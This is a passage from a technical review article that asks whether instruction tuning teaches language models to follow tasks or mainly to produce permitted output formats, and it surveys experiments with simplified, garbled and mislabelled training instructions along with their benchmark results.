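# Does Instruction Tuning Teach Models to Follow Tasks or Only to Produce the Right Output Format?

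## What is instruction tuning, and what might it teach?

Instruction tuning turns a language model that predicts text into one that responds to requests. Developers train the model further on written instructions paired with good responses, such as a question with its answer or an article with its summary. Afterwards, someone who asks the model for a translation usually gets one. This suggests that the training teaches the model to do what an instruction asks, but it may mostly teach what an answer should look like. Several experiments since 2023 cast doubt on the first explanation. Researchers stripped down the training instructions, filled them with wrong examples, or left them out altogether, and got results close to those of ordinary instruction tuning.

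What instruction tuning might teach depends on the model it starts from. A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns from general text, mostly from the web. Its one skill is predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and it writes by picking one, adding it to the end and repeating. This procedure treats a request like any other text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with "What is the capital of Germany?" because lists of questions are common.

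Lambert also shows a real sample in which a base model gives the right answer but doesn't stop there. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model built on the same base, gave two sentences about Bush's time in office and stopped.

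Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might start explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if guessing how a random web page would continue. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

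### The training step

Training works by pushing down a number, the loss. For k pairs of instruction and response, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, write the loss as an average:

loss(θ) = (1/k) × Σᵢ −log p_θ(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and p_θ(response | instruction) is the probability the model assigns to the whole response, given the instruction. That probability is a product over the response's tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and each token adds its own penalty. The penalty is about 0.7 for a token the model gave probability 0.5 and about 4.6 for one it gave probability 0.01. Training adjusts θ to make the tokens with high penalties more likely.

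Lambert points out that instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining. The data differ, and developers mask the instruction, so the model sees the instruction's tokens but is trained to predict only the response.

Each training example is one long string of tokens: a beginning-of-text token, a marker for the user's part, the request ("Give me a recipe for tiramisu"), a marker for the assistant's part, the response ("Tiramisu is made by..."), and an end token. When people use the finished model, software builds the same kind of string but stops after the assistant's marker, and the model continues it until it produces the end token. A tuned model is therefore still continuing text, but the text is a transcript in which a helpful reply comes next.

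Hewitt and colleagues describe two things that instruction tuning could teach. The first is that a request is something to fulfil and not a pattern to extend, so a model asked for a tiramisu recipe shouldn't continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". The second is that strings resembling the training response are good to produce. Neither amounts to understanding the request, and the loss doesn't require that understanding. It measures only how probable the model makes the response, whether the model gets there by working through the instruction or by some shortcut.

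Instruction tuning is now the first stage of post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. Lambert describes later stages that train the model on human preferences and then use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing power. Current commercial assistants have gone through all of these stages. Most of the relevant experiments isolate instruction tuning, usually in small open models, which limits how far their results generalize.

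### Labelled tasks and user requests

The term "instruction tuning" covers two lines of research, which Kung and Peng (2023) distinguish in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* by what the model is meant to generalize to.

The older line of research aims for generalization to unseen tasks. Researchers collect many labelled datasets from natural language processing (sentiment analysis, translation, question answering), write instructions for them, tune a model on most of the tasks and test it on the rest. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) provided the largest such collection in the early work, expanding the 61 tasks of an earlier dataset, Natural Instructions, to 1,616. Each task has a plain-language definition, averaging 57 words, and usually some examples of right and wrong answers. One definition, which Kung and Peng reproduce, presents a short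 story with two possible middles and asks which of them makes the story incoherent, "1" or "2". The task definition is all the text that describes what to do, and the output space is the set of permitted answers, here just those two digits. Wang and colleagues write the goal as M(I, x) = y, meaning that the model M, given the instruction I and an input x, should produce the output y for tasks whose examples it never trained on. They reserved 119 English tasks for the test.

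FLAN, a model from Google, followed the same plan with 62 datasets. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, grouped these into clusters by type of task and kept a whole cluster out of training whenever they tested on it. A model tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) was therefore tuned without any inference data. FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in the prompt. Wei and colleagues hoped that tuning would teach the model to "follow instructions", including for tasks left out of training. Tuning improved results on held-out tasks in models of 68 and 137 billion parameters but hurt them in models of 8 billion or fewer, possibly because the small models used their whole capacity on the training tasks.

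Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, reported similar success with T0, a model that matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of the size. They drew a more careful conclusion, claiming only that instructions help and staying agnostic about why, because earlier work had already cast doubt on whether the meaning of a prompt matters much.

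The newer line of work tunes models on the kinds of requests people type, rather than on tasks with label sets. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write example responses to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the contractors. They used these for supervised tuning, which came before reinforcement learning. Of the customer prompts they categorised, 46% asked for a piece of writing and only 3.5% for a classification. Alpaca, a 2023 Stanford model tuned on 52,000 instruction–response pairs, also belongs to this line.

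The two kinds of data don't substitute for each other. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections, then had people compare each version's answers to customers' prompts with those of their own supervised model. The T0 version won 27% of the comparisons and the FLAN version 30%. Academic datasets lean towards tasks that a program can grade, while customers mostly wanted other kinds of task. We may therefore learn little about chatbots from an experiment on labelled tasks, and vice versa.

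Each line of research measures performance differently. Exact match is the share of outputs identical to the reference answer, and it suits classification. For tasks with free-form answers, researchers use ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit based on the longest sequence of words that an output shares, in order, with the reference. Win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which a judge, either a person or another language model, prefers one model's response to the other's, so 50% means the two models are tied.

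All three measures can make a model look better than it is. Wang and colleagues found that copying the input scores well under ROUGE-L on tasks such as correcting grammar, where the right answer is nearly the same as the input. Win rate depends on the judge's preferences, and judges tend to favor longer responses, so Hewitt and colleagues use a version that corrects for length. By that measure, an untuned Llama-2-7B wins 2.4% of the time against its instruction-tuned counterpart.

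### Three things called format

The sceptical reading is that tuning teaches "format". Unfortunately, researchers use the word for at least three different things.

In work on labelled tasks, an answer has the right format if it is one of the permitted labels. If those are "positive" and "negative", then "negative" has the right format even when the review is glowing, and "The reviewer loved it" has the wrong one. When Kung and Peng ran T0 on the Super-NaturalInstructions tests, only 65% of its answers to classification tasks were permitted labels, and its exact match was 34%. They then blocked every output except the permitted labels, and exact match rose to 51% with no change to the model's parameters. Formatting errors had hidden a third of that final score, so the first score understated how well T0 could do the tasks.

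In work on chatbots, format is closer to style, meaning the tone, layout and length that people expect from an assistant. *LIMA* (2023) uses the word in this sense. It collected 1,000 training examples with varied requests and a uniform assistant style, and proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis that a model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining, while alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis never defines "formats" precisely.

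Finally, format can mean answering at all rather than continuing the text. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this separately from quality. They gave 500 mathematics questions to several base models and had another model judge whether each output tried to answer the question or continued it. With no template around the question (no markers, no description of a conversation), DeepSeek-V3-Base, which they describe as a nearly pure base model, had the lowest answering rate of the models tested. The Qwen2.5 base models answered 100% of the time.

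That last figure complicates research across the field. Qwen's developers included question–answer data from chat models in the pretraining of the mathematical versions, so Liu and colleagues suspect that these "base" models are already partly tuned. If a little tuning greatly improves such a model, the pretraining data may be responsible. Hewitt and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their experiments on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose pretraining data contained no deliberately added instruction-tuning data.

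Wrapping a question in a template can also greatly lower a model's score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38% across five mathematics benchmarks when given only the questions, and 0% when the same questions came inside a template that described a conversation and asked for the reasoning and answer in tags.

A model can get one kind of format right without the others. Asked whether a review is positive or negative, it might reply, "What a lovely review! The writer clearly enjoyed the film." This answers the question in the style of an assistant, but scores zero on exact match because it isn't one of the expected labels. Evidence that tuning teaches a model to stick to labels therefore doesn't show that it teaches style, and neither kind of evidence shows that the model has failed to learn the task.

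### Two policies with the same training loss

Suppose the training data include film reviews with the instruction to say whether each is positive or negative. A model might learn either of two policies, or rules for getting from input to output. It might learn to follow the instruction, or to recognise a film review and output the label that reviews like it usually get, regardless of the instruction.

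| Instruction | Review | Policy that obeys the definition | Policy that recognises reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether the review is positive or negative | "A delight from start to finish" | positive | positive |
| Say whether the review is positive or negative | "Two hours I won't get back" | negative | negative |
| Say the opposite of the review's sentiment | "A delight from start to finish" | negative | positive |

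The policies give different responses only in the last row. If training includes only the first two kinds of row, their loss is equal, and more training on such data cannot favour one over the other. Which policy the model learns must then depend on something else, such as which one the base model can reach with the smaller change.

The first policy has the intended objective, which is to do what the instruction asks, even when the request is new or odd. The second has a proxy objective, a different rule that produces the same behaviour on the training data but can produce different behaviour elsewhere. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a model competently pursues such an unintended goal in new situations. Another proxy would be to read only the list of labels in the definition and pick whichever label seems to go with the input, which would look a lot like following instructions.

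A proxy for following instructions is less likely to work when the training data are more varied. Wei and colleagues included some templates that reversed a task, such as asking the model to write a film review instead of classifying one. A model that prints a sentiment label for any input about films would fail on these. But the input also looks different in these templates, so a model that only recognises situations could probably handle them by learning to recognise a few more.

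Success on held-out tasks is better evidence that a model has learned the intended objective, since it can't have picked up the usual answer from tuning data that never contained the task. But it could have picked it up during pretraining. Sanh and colleagues note that the web has whole sites of trivia questions and answers, which amount to labelled training data for question answering.

A third possibility is that tuning builds very little and mostly selects an ability that the base model already had. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), suggests this when it describes the training as a way to unlock capabilities that were hard to bring out by prompting. The reason it gives is that the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert calls this view elicitation and gives the example of OLMoE, a small open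 model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 in a second version that changed only the post-training. The increase shows how much a fixed base model can gain, but not that the base model already had all of that ability, because post-training data can also teach skills. Lambert thinks elicitation describes light tuning better than the heavy reinforcement learning behind recent frontier models.

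The idea that instruction tuning selects a behaviour learned in pretraining explains where the behaviour came from, but not which behaviour it is. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its tuning data. They took this as a sign that the model had generalized the notion of following instructions. But GPT-3 could equally have had that notion already, and Kung and Peng concede that their experiments did not examine how much a pretrained model understands instructions before tuning. Long pretraining also does not obviously favour the intended objective. The web is full of reviews with star ratings, which give a model practice at guessing a review's usual label, but it is also full of exercises and how-to threads, where the text after a request does what the request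 asked.

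## What happens when training instructions are simplified or their examples are wrong?

If instruction tuning teaches a model to use the meaning of an instruction, then tuning on instructions that contain less information should produce a worse model. Researchers first tried this kind of test on in-context learning, where the prompt contains a few solved examples, called demonstrations, followed by a new input, and the model continues the text with its parameters unchanged.

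### Wrong labels and misleading questions in prompts

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with labels picked at random from the permitted set. A sentiment prompt might then contain 16 film reviews, about half of them with the wrong label. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. For nearly all the models, scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores more, by 5 to 16 points under the usual way of scoring answers. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing which answers are possible, what the inputs look like and how the text is laid out. They suspected that instructions work in much the same way, by bringing out an ability the model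 already has.

More recent work also suggests that small base models treat the labels in a prompt as the full list of possible answers. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six such models eight demonstrations that all had the label "cat", then a description of a dog. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51–86% when the demonstrations included both labels. When the labels were instead five nonsense words, four models put 42–67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

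Random labels have a small effect on average, but not in every case. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (Kim et al., 2022) found a gap of about 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels on a hate-speech dataset with GPT-J, one of the models Min and colleagues had used. Wrong labels mattered least on tasks the model could barely do in the first place.

Model size also affects whether a model follows wrong examples. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped every label in the demonstrations, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative ones "positive". Small models kept giving the usual answers, but the accuracy of a large OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly gave the swapped labels.

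Instruction tuning weakened models' ability to follow swapped labels in demonstrations. A model that follows them should score below chance when its answers are graded against the original labels. Google's base model PaLM scored as low as 31%, while its tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never scored below chance. One likely reason is that the tuning data had natural labels, so a model could often do well by relying on their ordinary meaning and ignoring the demonstrations. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), tuning on arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow swapped labels, since the model had to use the demonstrations to learn what the symbols meant.

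Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, changed the question in the prompt instead of the examples. They tested models on natural language inference, with the answers "yes" and "no", and wrote more than 30 templates for presenting the two sentences. Some templates contained the right question, such as whether the first sentence justifies the second. Others contained a different question, such as whether the text is sports news, or an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes. Models given a few labelled examples to learn from did as well with the irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions.

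Without examples, T0++, a version of T0 tuned on more datasets, scored 78% on natural language inference with the question "Is that grammatically correct?" in the prompt, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences in the data are grammatical, so a model that answered that question would have scored about 53%. But the wording did have some effect. Without examples, T0++ was the only model that did better on average with proper instructions than with any other kind of template.

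The choice of answer words often mattered more than the template. When a small model called ALBERT was trained on 32 examples, swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered its median accuracy by 22 points.

### How Kung and Peng altered the training data

Kung and Peng studied the question in training rather than prompting. They tuned T5-Large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on the 119 reserved English tasks. They varied the training data from 10 to 800 instances per task, where an instance is one input with its correct output. Each prompt normally contained a task definition, one or two worked examples and an input, and the model learned to produce the correct output.

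One experiment changed the definitions. The original version was the text that people had written for the dataset, the simplified version kept only the output space, and the empty version had no text at all. Kung and Peng trained a separate model on each version and tested it on the same version, always with two worked examples in the prompt. Here are three of their alterations, with the original definitions summarised:

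| Original definition | Simplified definition |
| --- | --- |
| Read a short story with two possible middles and pick the one that makes it incoherent, 1 or 2 | "Label: 1. Label: 2." |
| Turn a command into a sequence of actions from a fixed list | "Combined Label: I_LOOK. Combined Label: I_WALK." and so on through the list |
| Write a question about a paragraph, with one clear answer in the paragraph | (nothing) |

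The simplified text for the first task has no mention of stories or coherence. For tasks with open-ended answers, which Kung and Peng call generative, simplification removes the whole definition, so the experiment compares having a definition with having none.

The other experiment kept the definitions and changed the worked example, with only one now in each prompt. Kung and Peng trained one model with correct examples, one with "delusive" examples, and one with none. In a delusive example, the output is of the right kind but wrong. For instance, one task in the dataset is to complete analogies about containers. Given "soda : can. water : ?", the correct answer is "bottle", and a delusive example might name some other container. Kung and Peng took the delusive examples from wrong answers already included in the dataset. They tested all three models on prompts with correct examples, and then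 on prompts with delusive ones.

Only the worked example was wrong. The target output for the main input was still correct, so the model learned to answer correctly after a misleading example.

### Almost equal scores

The simplified definitions worked almost as well as the originals at every amount of training data, on both classification and generative tasks. Incorrect ("delusive") examples worked as well as correct ones with up to 50 instances per task. With 200 or more, the model trained on correct examples performed slightly better.

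The full definitions did give slightly higher ROUGE-L scores on classification tasks, and Kung and Peng traced some of this difference to one task. It asks what a number in a text stands for, such as a year, an age or something mentioned elsewhere in the text. For 94% of the test items, the number stands for something mentioned elsewhere, and the correct answer is "REFERENCE" followed by words from the text. The model trained on full definitions and the one trained on simplified definitions both failed to get any of these answers exactly right. But the first answered "REFERENCE" 55% of the time and the second only 4%, so the first got 33.8 more points for partial matches. The full definition contains the word "reference" eight times, and Kung and Peng suspect that this repetition made the model give that answer more often. If so, the extra text raised the score without helping the model understand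 the task.

Other models gave similar results. Kung and Peng retrained the 3-billion-parameter version of T0 on its own data. The overall score was 61.93 with the original prompts and 60.69 with simplified ones. They also repeated the definition experiment on LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and on Alpaca-7B, Stanford's tuned version of it. The prompts in these tests had one worked example.

| Model | Definition | Classification (exact match, %) | Generative (ROUGE-L) |
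| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA, untuned | original | 4.40 | 14.31 |
| LLaMA, trained on the tasks | original | 59.19 | 48.80 |
| LLaMA, trained on the tasks | simplified | 56.61 | 45.75 |
| Alpaca, no further training | original | 45.08 | 44.40 |
| Alpaca, no further training | simplified | 41.66 | 34.80 |
| Alpaca, trained on the tasks | original | 59.33 | 48.69 |
| Alpaca, trained on the tasks | simplified | 56.17 | 45.69 |

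LLaMA gained about 55 points on classification with the original definitions and about 52 with the simplified ones. Kung and Peng concluded that models may use only the output space when they learn from instructions. Other researchers have since damaged the wording of training instructions or left them out.

### How far guessing can go

A model can get a respectable classification score without knowing which label is right, as long as it outputs only permitted labels. To measure this, Kung and Peng added a baseline that picks one of a task's labels at random. It scored 42.6% on average, about what one would expect if most tasks had two or three labels.

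Untuned T5-Large gave a permitted label 27% of the time and scored 12.78%. After tuning on a single instance from each training task, it gave a permitted label 97% of the time and scored 43%, almost exactly what guessing would score.

An answer outside the permitted labels is always wrong, so the score is a product:

exact match = share of valid answers × accuracy among the valid answers

Dividing by the share of valid answers gives the accuracy among them:

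- before tuning: 12.78 / 27 ≈ 47%
- after tuning: 43 / 97 ≈ 44%

By this measure, the model became no better at choosing between labels. If accuracy among valid answers had stayed at 47%, the increase in valid answers alone would have raised the score to about 46%, more than the tuned model got. Nearly all of the early gain therefore seems to come from format.

However, the valid answers are not a random sample, and before tuning they are only about a quarter of the total. For example, half the items in a test might have two possible labels and the other half four. If an untuned model gave valid answers only on the two-label items, and guessed on those, about 50% of its valid answers would be correct. If a tuned model gave valid answers on every item and also got 50% right, dividing accuracy by the share of valid answers would show no improvement. But the tuned model would have learned something,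 because guessing on the whole test would give only 37.5%.

A model whose average score equals guessing could still do well on some tasks and be consistently wrong on others, so the average doesn't prove that it guesses on every task.

Restricted decoding, which limits the output to the permitted labels, avoids the selection problem. Kung and Peng applied it to T0 and to T5-Large tuned on 10 instances per task, but not to untuned T5-Large, where it would have been most useful.

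| Model | Valid answers | Exact match | Exact match divided by validity | Exact match with restricted decoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-Large, untuned | 27% | 12.78% | 47% | not reported |
| T5-Large, 1 instance per task | 97% | 43% | 44% | not reported |
| T5-Large, 10 instances per task | 96% | 44.29% | 46% | 47.12% |
| T0 | 65% | 34.03% | 53% | 51.31% |
| Random guessing | 100% | 42.6% | 42.6% | 42.6% |

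For T0, division gives an estimate of 53%, close to the 51.31% measured with restricted decoding. The questions to which T0 gave valid answers were therefore probably only a little easier than the rest. This may not be true of untuned T5-Large, because it gave far fewer valid answers.

Restricted decoding also reversed the ranking of the two tuned models. When T0 could write anything, it scored below random guessing and 10 points below the tuned T5-Large. With the restriction, it scored 4 points higher than the tuned T5-Large.

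T0 scored low partly because its developers had intended it to be used differently. Sanh, Webson and colleagues tested T0 by computing the probability of each permitted answer and choosing the most probable, so it never had to write a label itself. Wang and colleagues let models write freely on Super-NaturalInstructions because they considered this a more realistic test of an unseen task. Both methods are reasonable, but free writing measures knowledge of the format and of the answer together.

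The same problem affects much newer models. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked for the same answers in four layouts, including plain text and JSON, a format for structured data. Changing only the layout moved an untuned model's accuracy by up to 70 points on one benchmark and by 22.5 points on average across six tasks.

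They also found that limiting the length of answers can make tuning look helpful when it is harmful. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model Qwen3.5-9B scored 1% with a limit of 192 tokens and 14% after tuning, but these scores mostly measured whether a model stops early. With a limit of 768 tokens, the base model had more room to finish its reasoning and scored 24%, while the tuned model scored 14.5%.

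In some cases, training on an inference task in one layout raised accuracy by 41 to 46 points in that layout and by almost nothing in the other three. Gan and colleagues interpret this as a skill tied to its format, but the results would look much the same if the model had mostly learned to answer in that layout.

### Evidence that the models use more than format

Format can't account for all of the gains. With 200 instances per task, Kung and Peng's T5-Large scored 52% on classification, well above the 42.6% for guessing. LLaMA scored 59.19%. It scored 16.5 points above guessing with the original definitions and 14 points above with the simplified ones. The simplified definitions therefore kept about 84% of the gain over guessing, rather than the 95% suggested by the raw scores. This is still a lot, considering how little information about the tasks the simplified definitions contain.

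But the prompts also contained worked examples, and two stories with their answers give a reader a fair chance of working out that the task is to spot the incoherent version. In the experiment with delusive examples, the definition still explained the task. Kung and Peng damaged only one of these sources of information at a time, so their results may show that definitions and examples are largely interchangeable, rather than that models ignore what the task is.

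Wang and colleagues had measured this overlap on a larger T5 with 3 billion parameters. The model scored 45.0 on ROUGE-L when they trained and tested it with definitions alone, 49.3 with two worked examples alone and 54.3 with both. Either source alone produced most of the combined score, and adding a definition to the examples raised the score by only 5 points.

The experiment is also limited because its training and test conditions matched, so a model trained on simplified definitions was tested only on simplified definitions. Wang and colleagues tried mismatched conditions. When the test prompts contained only a definition, a model trained on two worked examples without definitions scored 22.4, half the score of the model trained on definitions. So training on definitions taught the model to use information in them that it couldn't use otherwise. Some of that information may again have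 been the list of labels, which the definitions usually include.

Damaging the prompt only at test time shows more directly what a trained model uses. Kung and Peng did this with Alpaca before giving it any further training. On generative tasks, its score fell from 44.40 to 34.80 when they removed the definition, even though one worked example remained. On classification, where the simplified definition still listed the labels, it fell by only 3.4 points. After further training on the tasks, the versions of Alpaca trained with and without definitions differed by just 3 points on generative tasks. Training without definitions apparently lets a model learn to rely on the examples instead, so the small gap doesn't mean that a model trained with definitions ignores them.

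The test with delusive examples supports the same conclusion. All three models, including the one trained on wrong examples, did worse when the examples in the test prompts were wrong. Some of the largest drops, of more than 20 points, were on analogy tasks, where a worked example shows directly how the two words in each pair are related. The models were therefore using the link between input and output in the examples, although they hadn't needed correct examples in training to learn to do so. Kung and Peng think this is compatible with the results of Min and colleagues, who tested classification and multiple-choice tasks rather than open-ended analogies.

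### The labels' meanings

The simplified definitions listed the labels without explaining them. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) tested label lists and label explanations separately on the same dataset. They sorted the content of every definition into categories, such as descriptions of the input, lists of labels and explanations of each label. They then deleted one kind of content at a time and retrained the model, keeping two worked examples in the prompt.

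T5-Large scored 47.55 with full definitions and 43.56 with none. The 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 53.63 and 44.26, so definitions raised the larger model's score by more than twice as much. Deleting everything about the labels lowered both models' scores to roughly what they were without definitions. This agrees with Kung and Peng's view that information about the output matters most. Deleting the descriptions of the input slightly raised the smaller model's score and lowered the larger one's by 2 points.

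The meanings of the labels mattered separately from the list. When Yin and colleagues deleted only the explanations, the larger model's classification score fell from 70.8 to 61.3 and the smaller model's from 60.2 to 57.4. The effect also depended on whether the model had met the labels in training:

| Deleted from the definitions | Labels that appeared in training | New labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
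| List of labels | +0.1 points | −15.9 points |
| Explanations of the labels | −13.2 points | −6.1 points |

A model needs the list of labels when the labels are new, because it has no other complete source for the allowed answers. When the labels are familiar, it can do without the list but still needs explanations of what each label means, since "yes" might mean that two sentences agree in one task and that a text is offensive in another. A model that had learned only to produce permitted labels would not need these explanations.

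Yin and colleagues also replaced the definitions with a short form listing each task's category, subject area, type of reasoning and labels. The larger model scored 53.21 with the form, almost the same as with full definitions, so it didn't need the prose. But the form is more informative than Kung and Peng's lists of labels, because a category name such as "textual entailment" indicates much of what to do.

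Yin and colleagues then shortened the definitions at test time for models that had trained on the full text. An automatic procedure removed any phrase whose loss didn't lower the score on 100 examples, which left 41% of the words. On new examples from the same tasks, the larger model scored 53.1 with the shortened definitions and 50.3 with the originals. The shortened definitions kept 80% of the explanations of labels but only about a third of the descriptions of inputs. These models seem to have used some parts of a definition and done slightly better without the rest.

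### What people do with the same prompts

Kung and Peng compared their models with an ideal reader who uses the whole instruction, and Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant prompts. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested that assumption by giving Webson and Pavlick's prompts to online workers. Each person got one test item, with no examples or feedback, so they couldn't learn the task by practice.

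When the prompt contained an irrelevant remark between the two sentences, people usually judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. With a remark about English inflections, 79% of their answers were correct as judgments of inference, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. People seem to treat inference as the natural task when given no instructions. A model's success with an irrelevant prompt is therefore poor evidence that it reads prompts differently from a person.

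People and most models responded differently to misleading prompts. If the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question, even though their answer was then wrong for the inference task. T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to do inference whatever the prompt asked. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but inconsistently.

Kung and Peng's simplified definitions are closer to the irrelevant remarks than to the misleading questions. They leave out what the task is but don't describe a different one, and the worked examples supply much of the missing information. A person who follows instructions carefully would probably do well on such prompts, and so would a model that recognises a familiar task and gives its usual answer.

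## When does the wording of training instructions matter?

Kung and Peng removed information from training instructions. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) garbled the instructions instead. They tuned four base models (Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion) on about 123,000 instruction–response pairs from three public collections.

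They made five versions of this data, with damage to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructions. They used six kinds of damage in equal shares: deleting common words such as "the" and "of", shuffling a quarter of the words, deleting a quarter, replacing a quarter with another model's guesses, inserting new words, and adding misspellings. The responses stayed intact, and so did any material that came with the instruction, such as a paragraph to shorten. Here is one instruction after three kinds of damage:

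| Damage | Instruction |
| --- | --- |
| None | Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter, easier to understand form. |
| Shuffled words | Rewrite shorter given paragraph in a easier, the to understand form. |
| Replaced words | Rewrite the previous paragraph in a new, easier to understand it. |
| Misspellings | Rewrite the givdn paragraphu in a shorter, easier to understand frm. |

A reader can still follow most of these instructions. Replacing words changes the meaning most here, since "new" doesn't mean "shorter", but the request to rewrite a paragraph more simply is still clear.

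### Scores that barely move

Tuning on damaged instructions worked about as well as tuning on clean ones. The table gives some of the scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks. The test prompts had intact instructions and a few worked examples.

| Model and test | Untuned | Tuned on clean instructions | Tuned on fully damaged instructions |
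| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 74.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama 70B, MMLU | 75.8 | 78.1 | 78.6 |
| Qwen 7B, BIG-Bench Hard, direct answers | 31.0 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| Qwen 72B, BIG-Bench Hard, direct answers | 26.4 | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Qwen 72B, BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning first | 82.7 | 83.8 | 83.6 |

We can't tell from the first row what tuning taught. Qwen 7B scored 74.3 on MMLU before any tuning, and tuning on clean instructions didn't raise that score, so there was no gain for damaged instructions to reduce. BIG-Bench Hard is more informative when the model has to answer directly. Tuning raised that score by about 20 points in the 7B model and 40 in the 72B model, and damaging every instruction barely changed either gain.

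Much of that gain probably comes from learning the answer format, though. Before tuning, the 72B model scored lower than the 7B model when answering directly, yet it scored 82.7 when it could write out its reasoning first. It was therefore able to do most of these tasks, but it probably often failed to give a bare answer in the expected form, which exact match counted as wrong. The training responses could correct this habit whatever state the instructions were in.

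In a smaller experiment, Alajrami and colleagues shuffled the words of every instruction in one collection and tuned Llama 8B on the result. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 33.5% before tuning to 60.2% with intact instructions and 61.3% with shuffled ones. Tuning changed the model's behaviour, but the word order of the instructions made little difference. However, a shuffled instruction to shorten a paragraph still contains words like "rewrite", "paragraph" and "shorter", and the paragraph itself was still readable.

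Garbling all the instructions at test time did lower scores on BIG-Bench Hard with reasoning. The Qwen 7B model tuned on clean instructions fell from 66.8 to 50.6, and the one tuned on garbled instructions fell from 66.6 to 53.8. If training on garbled instructions had taught the model to ignore instructions, its score should have fallen much less.

The scores on damaged GSM8K problems are not usable. Untuned Qwen 7B scored 79.9 on the original prompts and 12.5 when a quarter of them were damaged. Even if it had failed every damaged problem, it should have scored near 60 from the intact ones. Its score was higher, at 42.7, when all the prompts were damaged. Alajrami and colleagues don't explain how they calculated these figures.

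### When scrambling does harm

Yin and colleagues got a different result when they shuffled the words of the longer task definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions. Their larger model, the 3-billion-parameter T5, fell from 53.63 to 48.57, losing just over half of the gain from the definitions. The smaller T5 lost a similar share.

Two differences from the Llama experiment may explain this. Many of these definitions explain what each label means, and when words such as "first", "second", "simpler" and "otherwise" are shuffled, the reader can't tell which label goes with which case. Yin and colleagues also shuffled the definitions in the test, while the Llama model got intact test prompts, so some of the loss may come from reading scrambled text rather than from learning less in training.

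Another of their results is better evidence that the wording of training instructions changes what a model learns. When they deleted all information about labels from the definitions, the definitions of open-ended tasks didn't change, since those tasks have no labels. Yet the larger T5's score on new open-ended tasks fell from 41.17 to 35.53, about what it scored when no task had a definition (35.99). Yin and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and don't explain it. Perhaps the definitions of classification tasks had become so unhelpful that the model learned to rely less on definitions in general.

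Definitions helped the larger T5 more than the smaller one, and they helped BART-Large (400 million parameters) least, by 1.5 points. A null result in a small model may therefore not hold in a larger one.

Rewording can improve results too. Yin and colleagues rewrote each definition as three short entries, one each for the input, the action and the output. This raised the smaller T5's score from 47.50 to 50.84 and the larger one's from 54.08 to 55.58. They suspect that the models could not easily find the important parts of the original definitions because many people had written them in inconsistent ways.

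### One instruction and ten paraphrases

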